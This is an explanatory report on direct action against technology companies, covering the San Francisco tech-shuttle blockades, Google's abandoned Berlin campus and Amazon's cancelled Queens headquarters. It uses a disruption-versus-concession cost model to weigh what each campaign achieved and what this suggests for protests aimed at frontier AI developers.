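# Direct action against technology companies before AI safety activism: what it achieved and what it suggests for protests at AI developers

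## What direct action is and how to judge whether it worked

Direct action is protest in which people act against a target themselves, by blocking, occupying, refusing work or damaging property, instead of only asking an authority to act. Technology companies have faced a good deal of it since 2013. Activists in San Francisco blocked the private buses that take tech workers to their offices. Employees of Google and Microsoft occupied company premises over contracts with Israel, and residents of many American counties have organized to keep out data centers, the buildings full of servers that run online services and AI. The protesters' grievances were rents, war, policing, electricity and water. Few of them were trying to stop AI from becoming too powerful to control, but they used many of the tactics now available to people who are, often against the same companies.

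### Direct action and its neighbors

Civil disobedience overlaps with direct action but is not the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* entry gives the most widely accepted definition, from the philosopher John Rawls, as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or government policies. Campaigns against companies fit this only loosely, because the demand often concerns a firm's policy and the protesters may break an employer's rule instead of a law. They better fit a looser definition of civil disobedience as openly breaking a law or rule, without violence, to press a political demand.

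Lawful strikes and secret sabotage are both direct action but not civil disobedience. An example of such sabotage is tree-spiking, in which activists drive metal into trunks to stop loggers from felling them. "Direct" has a different meaning when philosophers apply it to civil disobedience. They call civil disobedience direct when people break the law they oppose, as Rosa Parks did on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and indirect when people break some other law to make their point. People who block a tech company's bus are therefore taking direct action but committing indirect civil disobedience, because they break traffic law without opposing it.

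Petitions, lawsuits and lobbying leave the decision to an executive, judge or legislator, and the target's business carries on in the meantime. Boycotts are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among legal forms of protest, next to petitions and authorized demonstrations, but also notes that they can count as coercive because they cost a business revenue.

Few campaigns use only one tactic. Young (2024) recounts that during the Montgomery bus boycott, Black residents, who made up about 75 percent of riders, walked, formed car pools or used Black-owned taxis. The boycott ended on December 20, 1956, after the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Browder v. Gayle* that segregation on buses was unconstitutional. Because the boycott and the lawsuit ran at the same time, it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Most campaigns against technology companies are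 difficult to judge for the same reason.

People who write about activism also distinguish an outside game, which is pressure from outside a company or government, such as a crowd at the gate, from an inside game, which is persuasion by insiders, such as an engineer arguing against a contract in a meeting. Employees who refuse to work or occupy an office do some of each, because they are insiders who have stopped relying on persuasion. In lecture slides on activism and firms, Soule (2021) listed the influence of outside activism on inside activism as an area for research, along with an indirect route in which a movement wins government regulation that changes what firms do.

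### When a company gives way

Martin Luther King Jr. thought civil disobedience could legitimately coerce, though some theorists hold that it may only persuade. After Montgomery he thought that appeals to conscience would fail without "some form of constructive coercive power", and he described direct action as a way to produce a crisis that forces negotiation. Events in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 fit his view. The boycott and the disruption around it moved the real estate businessman Sidney Smyer to lead the push for integration among the city's white elite, though, as Young tells it, he remained a staunch racist.

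Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University turned this kind of observation into a model, first in a 2006 article on how businesses responded to civil rights protest and then in a 2010 book. *Conclusion*, the book's closing chapter (Luders 2010), argued that the relative size of two costs generally predicts what a target will do. Disruption cost is the sales, time, staff, reputation and permits a company loses if the protest continues. Concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand. In the simplest version of the model, a company yields when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost.

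The full model sorts targets into four types, which Turner and De Fazio set out in a table in *Vacillators or Resisters*. A target with a high disruption cost and a low concession cost is an accommodator, and concedes. One with a low disruption cost and a high concession cost is a resister. If both costs are low, the target conforms to local custom. If both are high, it is a vacillator, and switches between token concessions, negotiation and repression.

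In a hypothetical example, protesters demand that each of three software firms drop a contract with a police force.

| Invented firm | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $6 million | $2 million | Yields |
| Birch | $1 million | $20 million | Resists |
| Cedar | $1.5 million a month, for 4 or 24 months | $20 million | Waits |

If Alder keeps its police contract, it will earn $2 million in profit but lose $3 million in sales and spend $2 million replacing engineers who quit and $1 million on security. It saves $4 million by giving in. Birch sells to many other police forces, which would object to a cancellation, so giving in would put $20 million at risk. The protest costs Birch $1 million, so it keeps the contract.

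Cedar's managers think the protest is equally likely to fade after four months, at a cost of $6 million, or to run for two years, at a cost of $36 million. Holding out to the end costs $21 million on average and conceding today costs $20 million, so under the simple rule they should concede. But they can also wait four months and concede only if the protest is still running. They would then lose $6 million if it fades and $26 million if it doesn't, an average of $16 million, which is less than either alternative. A gesture can reduce the cost of waiting further. If spending half a million dollars on an ethics review raises the chance of the protest fading to 70 percent, the average falls to $12.5 million, including the review.

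Luders's table has no column for time, but Cedar fits his description of a vacillator, and adding time suggests why such firms stall and what would make them concede. Without the ethics review, conceding at once would cost the firm least as soon as its managers put the chance of the protest fading below 30 percent. Protesters facing a firm like Cedar therefore have a lot to gain from showing early that they will still be there in two years.

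The less obvious half of the model is the concession cost, meaning what a target loses by giving in. A target can lose little by granting even a very unpopular demand. White opinion in the American South strongly favored segregation, but Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, pointed out that relatively few white Southerners drew significant benefits from segregated lunch counters or schools, so most had little to lose by giving way. Luders (2010), in *Local Struggles*, traced how targets also weighed what third parties would do if they gave in or refused. A store owner, for example, had to consider that white customers might boycott an integrated counter.

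The best test of this idea comes from *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, in which Biggs and Andrews (2015) studied the sit-ins of 1960, when Black students sat down at lunch counters that refused to serve them. They compared 334 Southern cities, 66 of which had sit-ins between February 1 and April 14 of that year. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had desegregated lunch counters. After allowing for the strength of local civil rights groups, the segregationist vote, Black incomes and many other factors, Biggs and Andrews found that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. That would raise a 20 percent chance to roughly 56 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 1.5 to 16 times, but the effect was similar (about 4.3 times) when they compared only cities within the same state.

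This is better evidence for the broad claim that disruption works on businesses than for the exact inequality, since nobody measured the two costs store by store. Biggs and Andrews also caution against generalizing too far, because the stores stood in busy downtowns and already relied partly on Black customers, and the sit-ins came as a wave across a whole region. They expect disruption to do less where few people see it and where the target does not depend on the movement's supporters. This matters for technology companies, because a firm that sells cloud computing to governments needs very little from the people protesting outside. It does need its engineers, and when it wants to build, it needs approval from veto holders, bodies such as zoning boards and legislatures that can stop a project by refusing it.

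Turner and De Fazio found a different weakness when they applied the model to Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers confronted a unionist government. Most of the cabinet behaved as vacillators, banning marches but also offering partial reforms. The home affairs minister, William Craig, faced the same pressures but resisted, and he kept resisting for years after he lost his post. They concluded that the model should also account for conviction and emotion. Company founders have convictions too, and some have enough control over their firms to act on them at a loss.

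When the model is applied to a past campaign, it can't be proved wrong if the only evidence that disruption was costly is that the company gave in. Evidence of the costs has to come from somewhere else, such as sales figures, resignations, internal messages or a permit deadline.

### Five questions for every case

To judge whether a campaign worked, we need to know what the protesters demanded, what the target granted, what would have happened without the protest, how long the concession lasted, and whether another supplier or site took over what the target gave up. All five matter because a campaign can do well on one and badly on another.

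Even the demand can be hard to identify. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* notes that movements often have very general goals, such as "saving the environment", and that factions within them disagree about what they want. It is safest to use what the organizers asked for before they knew the result, and to assess each demand separately, because one may be much harder for the target to grant than another. In Northern Ireland the marchers wanted fair access to public housing and votes for all adults in local elections. The government's reform package of November 1968, the Five-Point Plan, offered some concessions on housing and an official to hear complaints. It left out the main demand, universal suffrage, which the government's own voters would have found hardest to forgive.

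The most important concession may also come from someone other than the protest's target. *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (Andrews and Gaby, 2015) examines President Kennedy's decision in 1963 to pursue major civil rights legislation. Most of the protest had targeted local businesses, but the movement influenced national politicians, an effect that would be missed by looking only at the businesses.

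The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the protest, is the hardest of the five to establish. Durability, meaning how long a concession stays in force, is easier to observe but can take years to judge, because a company can cancel a contract and sign a similar one several years later.

Even if a company keeps its concession, substitution can undo the protesters' victory, because the activity they opposed may move to another company or place. Biggs and Andrews cite a study by Jacobson and Royer of violence at American abortion clinics, a far more extreme tactic than a sit-in. Abortion rates fell in the area around an attacked clinic, but the effect was short-lived, and rates rose in nearby areas. Likewise, a rival can pick up a contract that a technology company drops, and a developer can move a data center to the next county.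 Whether that counts as failure depends on the demand. If the data center moves, residents who wanted it away from their wells have succeeded, but people who wanted nobody to build it have gained at most some delay.

### Why timing does not prove cause

A company that drops a project three weeks after a protest may have done so for other reasons. Managers may have decided months earlier, or they may have been responding to a falling market, a new law or a lost customer. Executives may also find it convenient to credit the protesters, or to deny them credit. Even proof that a protest cost a firm money does not show that the protest worked. Biggs and Andrews point out that studies linking protests to lower share prices do not establish that the costs were large enough to extract real concessions.

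Protesters also choose where to act, and they may choose places that were about to change anyway. The sit-ins were more common in cities where fewer people voted for strict segregationists, and those cities were also more ready to desegregate. Simply comparing cities with and without sit-ins would therefore have overstated the sit-ins' effect, so Biggs and Andrews adjusted for this difference.

The opposite mistake is to underestimate protest by overlooking its effects in places that had little or none. Some cities desegregated their lunch counters with little or no protest of their own, and sit-ins in neighboring cities made this more likely, perhaps because owners hoped to avoid trouble. Biggs and Andrews mention a similar finding by Ingram, Yue and Rao that Walmart was less likely to open a proposed store if protesters had already blocked one nearby.

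For most campaigns against technology companies, there is no set of 334 cities to compare. Researchers have to piece together what the company had already planned, what similar firms did when nobody protested, what else happened in the same weeks, and what decision-makers told each other in private. Turner and De Fazio could read the minutes of a cabinet meeting held two days before the Five-Point Plan. At that meeting, the police warned that order might collapse without a political answer, and ministers discussed a threat from London to impose universal suffrage. Companies rarely release such records, although leaks and court cases sometimes expose them. Without this evidence, researchers can often conclude only that the protest probably contributed.

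### Protest over advanced AI

Public protest over the catastrophic dangers of advanced AI dates from 2023, according to *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. PauseAI, a Dutch-founded group, started that May. Its *About Us* page lists a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action, though its own list of protests has entries for Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier. The Brussels protesters wanted governments to hold a summit on AI risks and pause development (PauseAI, 2023), which was a request to an authority more than direct action. A separate group, Stop AI, later took direct action at OpenAI. These groups have a record of only three years, and they target companies that are also young, the frontier AI developers that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google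 DeepMind. *Go Mobilize* therefore looked for lessons in the European protests of the late 1990s against genetically modified crops. Campaigns against technology companies are a closer match in some respects. Several of them targeted Google, and a blocked entrance or a resigning engineer harms a firm in much the same way whether the grievance is rent, war or human extinction. What the firm would lose by conceding may be very different, since a company can drop one contract and carry on, while a pause would stop the work on which a frontier developer depends.

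## The San Francisco tech-shuttle blockades, 2013 to 2018

Google started a private bus service from San Francisco to its Silicon Valley offices in 2004, with two stops in the city and 155 passengers a day. By 2014 it had about 57 buses making 180 runs a day, and Apple, Facebook, Genentech and other companies ran shuttles too, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Memo to Supervisor Mar* (2014), a study by the city's budget and legislative analyst. State law did not allow these buses to use stops reserved for Muni, the city's public transit system, but many picked up passengers there. Meanwhile, rents and evictions were rising. Tenant groups blamed the tech industry for both and came to see the large white buses as a symbol of it.

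### The first blockade

On the morning of December 9, 2013, protesters waited for a Google bus in an alley near 24th and Valencia streets, in San Francisco's Mission District. Mission Local reported that they silently surrounded the bus as workers boarded, and that they set up barricades and formed a human chain. A direct action collective called Heart of the City organized the protest with tenant and housing rights advocates. Wearing fluorescent vests, they posed as officers of an invented city agency, the San Francisco Displacement and Neighborhood Impact Agency, and issued the bus a ticket. Max Alper, a union organizer, played an angry Google employee and shouted that people who couldn't afford the city should leave. He later called this political theater, according to LocalWiki's *Google Bus Protests*.

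The $271 fine on the ticket was the amount the city could charge any private vehicle that stopped in a Muni zone. In a press release published by KQED (2013), the organizers put the total owed at $1 billion for two years' use of more than 200 stops. In the organizer's account that Dreyer gives in *Google Bus Blockades for a Right to the City*, the collective demanded that the city charge the tech industry for its impact and spend the money on affordable housing, eviction defense, public transit and measures against property speculation.

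The collective reached $1 billion by assuming about 7,100 stops each working day, a number that Dreyer attributes to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs Muni. The multiplication is right, since 7,100 stops at $271 each come to $1,924,100 a day, or just over $1 billion over two years of 260 working days each. But later counts were much lower. The city's analyst, using SFMTA data, put the number in Muni zones at 4,121 a day. SFMTA's *Commuter Shuttle Pilot Program Evaluation Report* (2015) gave still lower estimates for the zones where the agency later let shuttles stop.

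| Count | Stops per weekday | Two years of fines at $271 |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters, December 2013 | 7,100 | $1,001 million |
| City analyst, March 2014 | 4,121 | $581 million |
| Permitted zones, June 2014 | 2,302 | $324 million |
| Permitted zones, July 2015 | 2,978 | $420 million |

These counts don't all measure the same thing. About half of the known shuttle stops were in Muni zones, and the rest were in off-street lots or at white curbs, where any vehicle may load for five minutes. The protesters' number may therefore include many legal stops. The two lowest counts, by contrast, leave out every stop outside the permitted zones.

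Google would also have owed only part of the total. Regional buses accounted for 6,500 of the more than 35,000 daily boardings in SFMTA's *Private Commuter Shuttles Policy Draft Proposal* (2014). The rest were on shuttles within San Francisco, many of them run by hospitals, universities and office buildings. Drivers would surely also have changed their habits after the first few tickets.

Still, the complaint behind the ticket was sound. From January 2011 to late February 2014, the city issued 13,385 citations for stopping illegally in a bus zone, and only about 45 of them, totaling $12,195 at $271 each, went to shuttles. SFMTA staff told the analyst that managers had never ordered officers to spare the shuttles, but that officers did not normally ticket one that was actively loading. In an internal email obtained by the local news site 48 Hills (2014), a vice-president at the shuttle operator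 Bauer's described a years-old "handshake agreement" with the agency over use of the stops.

### Oakland, Seattle and the later blockades

On December 20, 2013, protesters stopped three more buses, one carrying Apple workers in San Francisco and two carrying Google workers in Oakland, across the bay. Someone smashed a window on one of the Oakland buses. The Stanford Review's *Google Buses Targeted Over SF Housing Prices* reported that Occupy Oakland, a local offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street movement, quickly took credit. Another person slashed a bus tire in Oakland, and in April 2014 a protester climbed onto a Yahoo bus there and vomited on the windshield. A San Francisco organizer said the Oakland protests were not affiliated with the San Francisco groups.

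The damage helped make the dispute national news. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Bus stoppage*, listed violence and vandalism among the reasons newspapers in New York and Los Angeles had taken an interest in a San Francisco housing dispute. The damage is harder to connect to any concession, because the policy that followed came from San Francisco, where the protests were mostly peaceful. Google did apparently post security guards at its stops in January.

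Protesters in Seattle blocked a tech bus in February 2014, and Dreyer says the tactic also reached San Jose. In San Francisco, the blockades became more theatrical. On April 1, 2014, Heart of the City announced "Gmuni", a fictitious Google program that would let the public ride the shuttles for free. Protesters handed out passes at 24th and Valencia while acrobats in Google's colors blocked the bus. According to KQED's *Ahead of San Francisco Supervisors Hearing, Another Google Bus Protest*, 20 to 30 people took part, police told them to disperse, and the bus left after about 15 minutes. Police arrested nobody, which was typical of San Francisco, where protesters generally left on their own or when police told them to. Sporadic blockades continued until February 2016.

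Such short blockades disrupted the companies' work very little. On January 21, 2014, protesters held two buses at Eighth and Market streets for about 30 minutes. SFMTA later found that large regional shuttles carried 29 people on average as they left the city. At that average, holding two buses for half an hour would take up 29 hours of working time in total, and less if the passengers worked over the onboard Wi-Fi. Seven companies were making at least 273 runs every weekday. In Luders's model, the direct disruption cost was close to zero, so any serious pressure had to come through bad publicity or the city government.

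### The permit program

A few hours after the January 21 blockade, SFMTA's board unanimously approved an 18-month pilot program. Shuttle operators could apply for permits to use about 200 designated stops, many of them Muni stops, for $1 each time a bus stopped. KQED's *Yet Another Protest Against Tech Buses as San Francisco Adopts Shuttle Plan* describes two hours of sometimes angry public comment before the vote. Opponents thought the fee was far too low, and the organizers of that morning's march had already declared that "$1 doesn't stop displacement." Employees of tech and bus companies spoke in favor of the plan. The day before, Google had sent its staff a memo with talking points, urging them to attend.

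The companies had good reason to like the pilot. Until then, every shuttle stop in a Muni zone was illegal and risked a $271 fine, though the city rarely collected it. The emails obtained by 48 Hills show that Google had asked to be exempt from parking tickets while the city worked out a policy, and had hired a lobbying firm to try to stop the tickets. The pilot let Google use the zones legally for $1 a stop. With an average of 5.7 riders per stop, that was about 18 cents a rider, while a Muni passenger paid $2.

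A coalition of labor, tenant and environmental groups appealed to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. It argued that SFMTA should have studied the pilot's effects under the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires a review when a government action could significantly affect the environment. The coalition's lawyer, Richard Drury, counted the displacement of poorer residents among those effects. He also objected that planners had used the existing shuttle stops as their baseline even though those stops were illegal. That baseline made the pilot look like a small change.

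On April 1, 2014, the supervisors rejected the appeal by eight votes to two. Redmond (2014), in *Supervisors defy progessive community, approve Google Bus Project*, gives the fullest account of the hearing, but it is hardly neutral, since Redmond opposed the pilot and disclosed doing freelance work for a union that had joined the appeal. The opponents then sued the city in a suit dated May 1, which Dreyer writes they eventually lost. The suit did not stop the pilot from starting in August.

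SFMTA's board voted in November 2015 to replace the pilot with a one-year program, but opponents kept protesting. In February 2016 the supervisors worked out a compromise with the opponents and the companies, as KQED later reported. SFMTA agreed to cap the number of stops at 125 and to study whether a few central hubs could replace them. By that autumn the network had 109 stops. The new rules also restricted buses longer than 35 feet to main roads and required operators to use newer vehicles and share live location data. The rules worked well at keeping shuttles off prohibited streets, where the number fell from 195 a day in April 2016 to 15 a day in August.

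The fee rose to $3.67 a stop in July 2015, $7.31 in 2016 and $7.65 by October 2018. The board approved a continuing program in February 2017, and the fee was $8.60 in May 2023 (SFMTA, 2023). A planning error probably contributed to the first increase. SFMTA had expected to spread its costs over 4,121 stops a day, but the permitted zones had only about 2,300 just before the pilot began. The agency also paid for a ten-person enforcement team.

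None of this money could go to housing. California's Proposition 218 limited the fee to the cost of running the program, and another state law prevented the city from charging shuttles for the wear they caused to its streets. The city's analyst estimated that wear at $1.08 per mile for a large bus. To raise money for housing, the analyst suggested that the city negotiate a benefits agreement with the companies or ask voters for a special tax, which needed a two-thirds majority. The protesters had demanded a share of the industry's wealth, but the transit agency that responded had authority only over the curb and could do neither of these things by itself.

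Even that power was limited, because the state licensed the shuttles, the permit program was voluntary, and operators who left it could still drive on most streets and load at white curbs. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Commuter Shuttle Hub Study* (2016) estimated that replacing the dispersed stops with hubs, or with a much smaller network, would cut shuttle ridership by 24 to 45 percent, and that nearly all of the lost riders would drive instead. That estimate assumed that every operator would stay in the program, although several had indicated they might not.

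### What the protests can take credit for

Most of the pilot policy predated the protests, even though the board approved it six weeks after the first blockade. County planners began researching the shuttles in 2009. A county study described in Streetsblog SF's *New Study Recommends Augmenting the Benefits of Private Shuttle Service* (2010) recommended that shuttles share stops with public transit or get their own zones. Consultants surveyed riders and watched bus zones in 2012. In July 2013, more than four months before the first blockade, METRO Magazine (2013) reported that SFMTA was proposing an 18-month test in which private shuttles would pay a fee to share 100 Muni stops.

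By January the proposal had grown to 200 stops, which was hardly a concession to the protesters, though the network that opened in August had 101. Bauer's and the Bay Area Council, a business association, were among those who negotiated the final terms, according to METRO Magazine. The blockades may have hurried the vote, since the city had been studying the subject for nearly five years. But SFMTA told its board that the policy grew out of neighborhood complaints, and Google said in December that it was already working with the agency on a policy. San Francisco would very likely have adopted something similar without the protests.

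The case for crediting the blockades with stricter enforcement is stronger. Dreyer says the emails obtained by 48 Hills show that Google received more tickets after the blockades began. Under the pilot, SFMTA officers issued 1,200 citations to shuttles between August 2014 and the end of May 2015, compared with 45 in the preceding three years. The earlier figure covers only bus-zone violations, while the later one includes double-parking and other offenses, but the increase is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

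The companies could easily afford the tickets, though. If all 1,200 had carried a $271 fine, the total would have been about $325,000, divided among all the operators. SFMTA thought they would have accepted even a significant increase as "a cost of doing business". Ticketing every stop for a year, at the July 2015 rate, would have brought the fines to about $210 million. Operators would have moved to white curbs or off-street lots long before paying that much, but they would have had a strong reason to bargain. The city gave up this means of pressure in the pilot in exchange for $1 a stop.

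The protesters also deserve some credit for the February 2016 compromise, which the supervisors negotiated with them. It brought a cap, somewhat fewer stops and a study. The program has continued for years after the blockades ended, but its main lasting benefit, legal use of public bus stops, went to the companies.

Google's most visible concession was a $6.8 million donation in February 2014 to fund two years of free Muni passes for low-income young people. Public transit was one of the four things Heart of the City had wanted the money spent on, and the gift was about four times what SFMTA expected to raise from the pilot's fees. The timing suggests that the protests were a major reason for the donation, although no internal Google record confirms this. The amount was less than 1 percent of the $1 billion on the mock ticket, and because it was a donation, Google had no continuing obligation.

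Shuttle traffic did not shrink under the pilot. SFMTA's estimate of daily stops in the permitted zones rose by 29 percent, from 2,302 in June 2014 to 2,978 in July 2015. Half of that increase came from changes to the network, mainly the addition of 26 zones. Shuttles may already have been making uncounted stops at some of those places, so 29 percent probably overstates the real growth. But ridership kept rising, and KQED reported a 15 percent increase over the pilot by late 2016.

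SFMTA announced that shuttles were blocking Muni buses 35 percent less often per stop than before the pilot. But shuttles were also stopping about 80 percent more often at the 20 locations where staff collected the data. The agency's figures for those locations add up to 6.9 blocked Muni buses an hour before the pilot and 8 during it, an increase of about 17 percent. Muni passengers at those stops were therefore, if anything, slightly worse off, though the delays were small. SFMTA estimated that they averaged about four seconds per Muni run across the city.

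### Rents, evictions and publicity

The blockades made sense as housing protests only if the shuttles affected housing costs. Defenders of the shuttles argued that the buses took cars off the road. In SFMTA's survey of 546 riders in June 2015, 47 percent said they would drive to work alone without the shuttle, 29 percent would take public transit and about 14 percent would find a job closer to home. Only 5 percent said they would move closer to work. The agency distributed the survey through the shuttle operators and employers, and riders who wanted to keep the service had a reason to say they would drive. But an earlier survey of 394 regional riders, in SFMTA (2013), found that almost the same share, 49.5 percent, would drive alone, and it was done before the blockades began. The environmental case for keeping the buses was therefore fairly strong, but it was a weaker answer to Heart of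 the City, which had asked for money.

Estimates of how many riders would move away depended on what the survey asked. In 2013, two Berkeley graduate students asked 130 riders whether they would change where they lived if the service ended, and 40 percent said they would move closer to their jobs. SFMTA had asked how people would get to work, with moving as one of several answers. Applying the two surveys' percentages to the pilot's roughly 6,400 daily regional riders gives a range of about 300 to 2,600 people who would leave their neighborhoods, though not necessarily the city.

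At the April hearing, Supervisor Scott Wiener put the number of people who would leave at about 1,000 and asked whether that would matter in a city that had grown by 75,000. Drury answered that the effect was concentrated near the stops and added to other pressures. Both had a point. San Francisco built only about 1,500 homes a year in the decade to 2010, so the departure of even 1,000 people could have helped renters a little, but only once.

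Studies of rents near the stops could not establish whether the shuttles raised them. Alexandra Goldman, another Berkeley graduate student, compared rents within half a mile of five Google stops with rents between half a mile and a mile away. From 2010 to 2012, rents rose faster near the stops in seven of ten comparisons. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors memo pointed out that Goldman had compared different apartments in different years, had not adjusted for differences between neighborhoods, and had not looked at popular areas without shuttles. Companies also tended to put stops where their employees already lived. All 25 of the busiest stops in the pilot were at, or within two blocks of, stops that operators had requested.

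The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, an activist group, calculated that 69 percent of no-fault evictions, in which the tenant has done nothing wrong, happened within four blocks of a shuttle stop. There were more than 200 stops, so we can't tell whether 69 percent is high without knowing what share of the city's rental homes were also that close to one. The shuttles probably raised demand for housing near the stops, but nobody has shown by how much, or that they caused a particular number of evictions.

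In Dreyer's view, the blockades helped a movement grow and drew public attention to people who were losing their homes, though Dreyer does not claim a policy victory. More than a hundred media outlets covered the first blockade, and tenant organizers used the interest to introduce reporters to families facing eviction. The coverage was large for protests that involved no more than about a hundred people and delayed a few buses. It also left a lasting impression. In a 2026 interview about the city's tech booms, a 48 Hills journalist was still complaining that a parking officer had not ticketed a shuttle in a Muni stop.

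Dreyer gives no figures on whether the attention kept anyone housed. The attention did bring the subject to City Hall, where some supervisors raised rents and displacement when they debated the permanent program. But the hub study that came out of that debate left housing out, and the supervisors never passed the resolution recommending that the city's analyst examine it.

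## Google's Berlin campus and Amazon's New York headquarters

The San Francisco blockades delayed buses but did not make any company give up a site. Opponents in Berlin and New York achieved more. Google dropped a planned startup center in Berlin in October 2018, after nearly two years of local opposition, and Amazon canceled a headquarters in Queens in February 2019, three months after announcing it. Neither company has revived its plan, but each has since expanded elsewhere in the same city.

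### A startup center in Kreuzberg

In November 2016 Google announced that it would open a "Campus" in a former electrical substation in Berlin's Kreuzberg neighborhood. Google already ran these centers, which offer startups workspace, seminars and mentoring, in six cities, including London and Madrid. The Berlin site covered 3,000 square meters, but Google spokesman Ralf Bremer said at most ten Google employees would work there (Kunow 2017, *Die Anarchisten und das Amt*).

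Residents worried more about the startups' effect on rents. The Local's *How a grassroots group in Berlin took on Google* (2018) reported that average rents on new Berlin leases had risen 75 percent in a decade. The owner of a record shop across from the substation pointed out that the law limited residential rents but not commercial ones, and that his shop's rent had almost doubled in 14 years. People from San Francisco also came to the campaign's meetings and protests.

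The district government had the power to block the campus, and in April 2017 it refused Google a building permit. It cited noise, an extra floor that would break the density limit, and too little care for a protected building. Google could fix all of these problems, and by November the district had granted the permit (Kunow 2017, *Kaderschmiede mit Yoga-Stunde*). In return, Google agreed to close by 9:30 each evening instead of staying open around the clock, and to put a café in the basement instead of offices. After that, the campaign had no obvious body to appeal to that could still block the project.

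Opponents of the Berlin campus wanted different things. GloReiche, a neighborhood group, told Google to go to Adlershof, a technology park on the edge of the city. Anarchists who met in the same block as the substation opposed Google wherever it went. The Anarchist Library's *Breaking Google Campus* (2019), an anonymous participant's memoir, describes noise protests held on the first Friday of each month without being registered with the police, and an anti-Google newspaper with a circulation of 8,000. People also repeatedly spray-painted the substation. The participant thought turnout was low for Berlin at both the noise protests and the legal demonstrations.

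On September 7, 2018, activists occupied the building site. In a statement that Paul (2018) circulated, they demanded that Google "immediately and irrevocably" withdraw. The Local (2018) reported that the occupation lasted several hours, while The Next Web (2018) said police in riot gear broke it up quickly and eyewitnesses counted at least six arrests. Either way, Google lost very little building time, and the memoir mentions no other action that stopped work at the site.

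Less than seven weeks later, on October 24, Google announced that the building would go to two social organizations instead: Betterplace, an online donation platform, and Karuna, which helps children and young people in need. Google would also pay for the renovation and upkeep, an estimated €14.5 million, according to *Google Had Plans for a Trendy Campus in Berlin* (Dobush, 2018).

### Why Google gave up the building

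Google denied that the protesters had driven it out. "We don't let protests dictate what we do," Bremer said. He told the German broadcaster DW that Google had decided within a few months to split the space between startups and non-profits, and that talks with Betterplace and Karuna then led it to give them the whole space. Betterplace's spokeswoman, Carolin Silbernagl, partly confirmed this in DW's *Google leaves Berlin campus after demos* (2018), saying that the talks had started early but that Google's final decision surprised her. She also thought the company had realized it hadn't done enough at first to engage with the area.

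The activists attributed their success to the damage to Google's image. According to the memoir, security guards and a hostile neighborhood did not fit a company that wanted to be seen as friendly and open. A campaigner using the alias Larry Pageblank made a different argument to The Local, saying that Google had opened Campuses in six other cities and none had seen protests.

The comparison with six cities is weak because Kreuzberg also differed from them in its long history of squatting and left-wing activism. The talks Google cited may explain why these two organizations got the building, but they don't explain why Google gave up on a Berlin Campus when it could have looked for another site. Bremer said there were no plans for another site. The protests were probably the main reason, although no internal record has come out to confirm it.

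Google could give up the campus at little cost. DW put its annual revenue at about €80 billion, a rate at which it takes in €14.5 million in roughly an hour and a half. Google also kept its corporate office in Berlin. Because conceding cost so little, even modest disruption could be enough to bring it about, and Google was already paying for guards at the site day and night.

The handover has lasted. According to the memoir, Google promised the space for five years, and betterplace lab's *Campus in Kreuzberg substation becomes home for social commitment* (2019) announced an opening that August. BBFC's filming location guide *Neu genutztes Umspannwerk* still listed the building as a social coworking and event space in 2026.

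Google stayed in Berlin. *Google to open new Berlin office* (Walker, 2019) reported that in June 2019 the company confirmed it had bought a building in the central Mitte district, where it planned several hundred new jobs. It had meant to put only ten employees in Kreuzberg. Residents who had wanted Google off their street still got what they asked for, but the anarchists did not. The memoir includes a complaint that the charities were now improving Google's reputation.

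### Amazon chooses Queens

Amazon invited bids for a second headquarters (HQ2) in September 2017, and more than 200 places competed. In November 2018 it split the project between Arlington, Virginia, and Long Island City in Queens, New York, promising 25,000 jobs at each. The Queens total could reach 40,000 over 10 to 15 years, according to *NYC mayor defends Amazon deal at state budget hearing* (Carola, 2019). In return, Governor Andrew Cuomo and Mayor Bill de Blasio offered up to about $3 billion in state and city incentives, including a $500 million construction grant.

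Unions, community groups and local politicians attacked the deal at once. They objected to subsidizing a company whose chief executive, Jeff Bezos, was the world's richest person, and to Amazon's mostly non-union workforce, its alleged work for the federal immigration enforcement agency, and the secrecy of the negotiations. Rutgers' *Amazon kills New York City headquarters plan, but keeps HQ2 in Virginia* describes several protests and two City Council hearings at which members berated Amazon executives. This was mostly conventional politics, with little direct action. The project was going through a state authority that bypassed local oversight. The council therefore had no power over it, as Gothamist's *Amazon Cancels Plan To Open NYC Campus In Queens* (2019) pointed out, and the hearings were less threatening than they looked.

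That route gave a veto to another body, the state's Public Authorities Control Board, where any one voting member could block a project. The board had blocked a plan for a sports stadium in Manhattan in 2005. On February 4, 2019, the State Senate's majority leader, Andrea Stewart-Cousins, nominated Michael Gianaris, a senator from Queens and one of the deal's fiercest critics, to the board. The Democrats' Senate majority was new, according to The New York Times' *N.Y. Senate Picks Critic of Amazon Deal to Key Board*, so the opponents owed this opportunity partly to a recent election. Gianaris said he was "not looking to negotiate a better deal."

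Amazon withdrew ten days later, on February 14. In a statement, it blamed state and local politicians who "oppose our presence and will not work with us".

### A veto that nobody cast

Gianaris never joined the board. Cuomo, who had to approve the nomination, did not act on it, and later that month Stewart-Cousins nominated another senator instead. WNYC's *Amazon Opponent Passed Over for State Board* (2019) quotes an open letter in which Cuomo's budget director wrote that the governor would never have accepted an opponent of the project and had told Amazon so directly.

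If that is true, Amazon left despite a promise that Gianaris would not get the vote. Its statement suggests the promise wasn't enough because Amazon wanted officials who would be "supportive over the long-term". The company expected to build for at least a decade. Cuomo could keep one senator off a board, but he could not make the Senate majority support the project or guarantee who would hold office in 2029.

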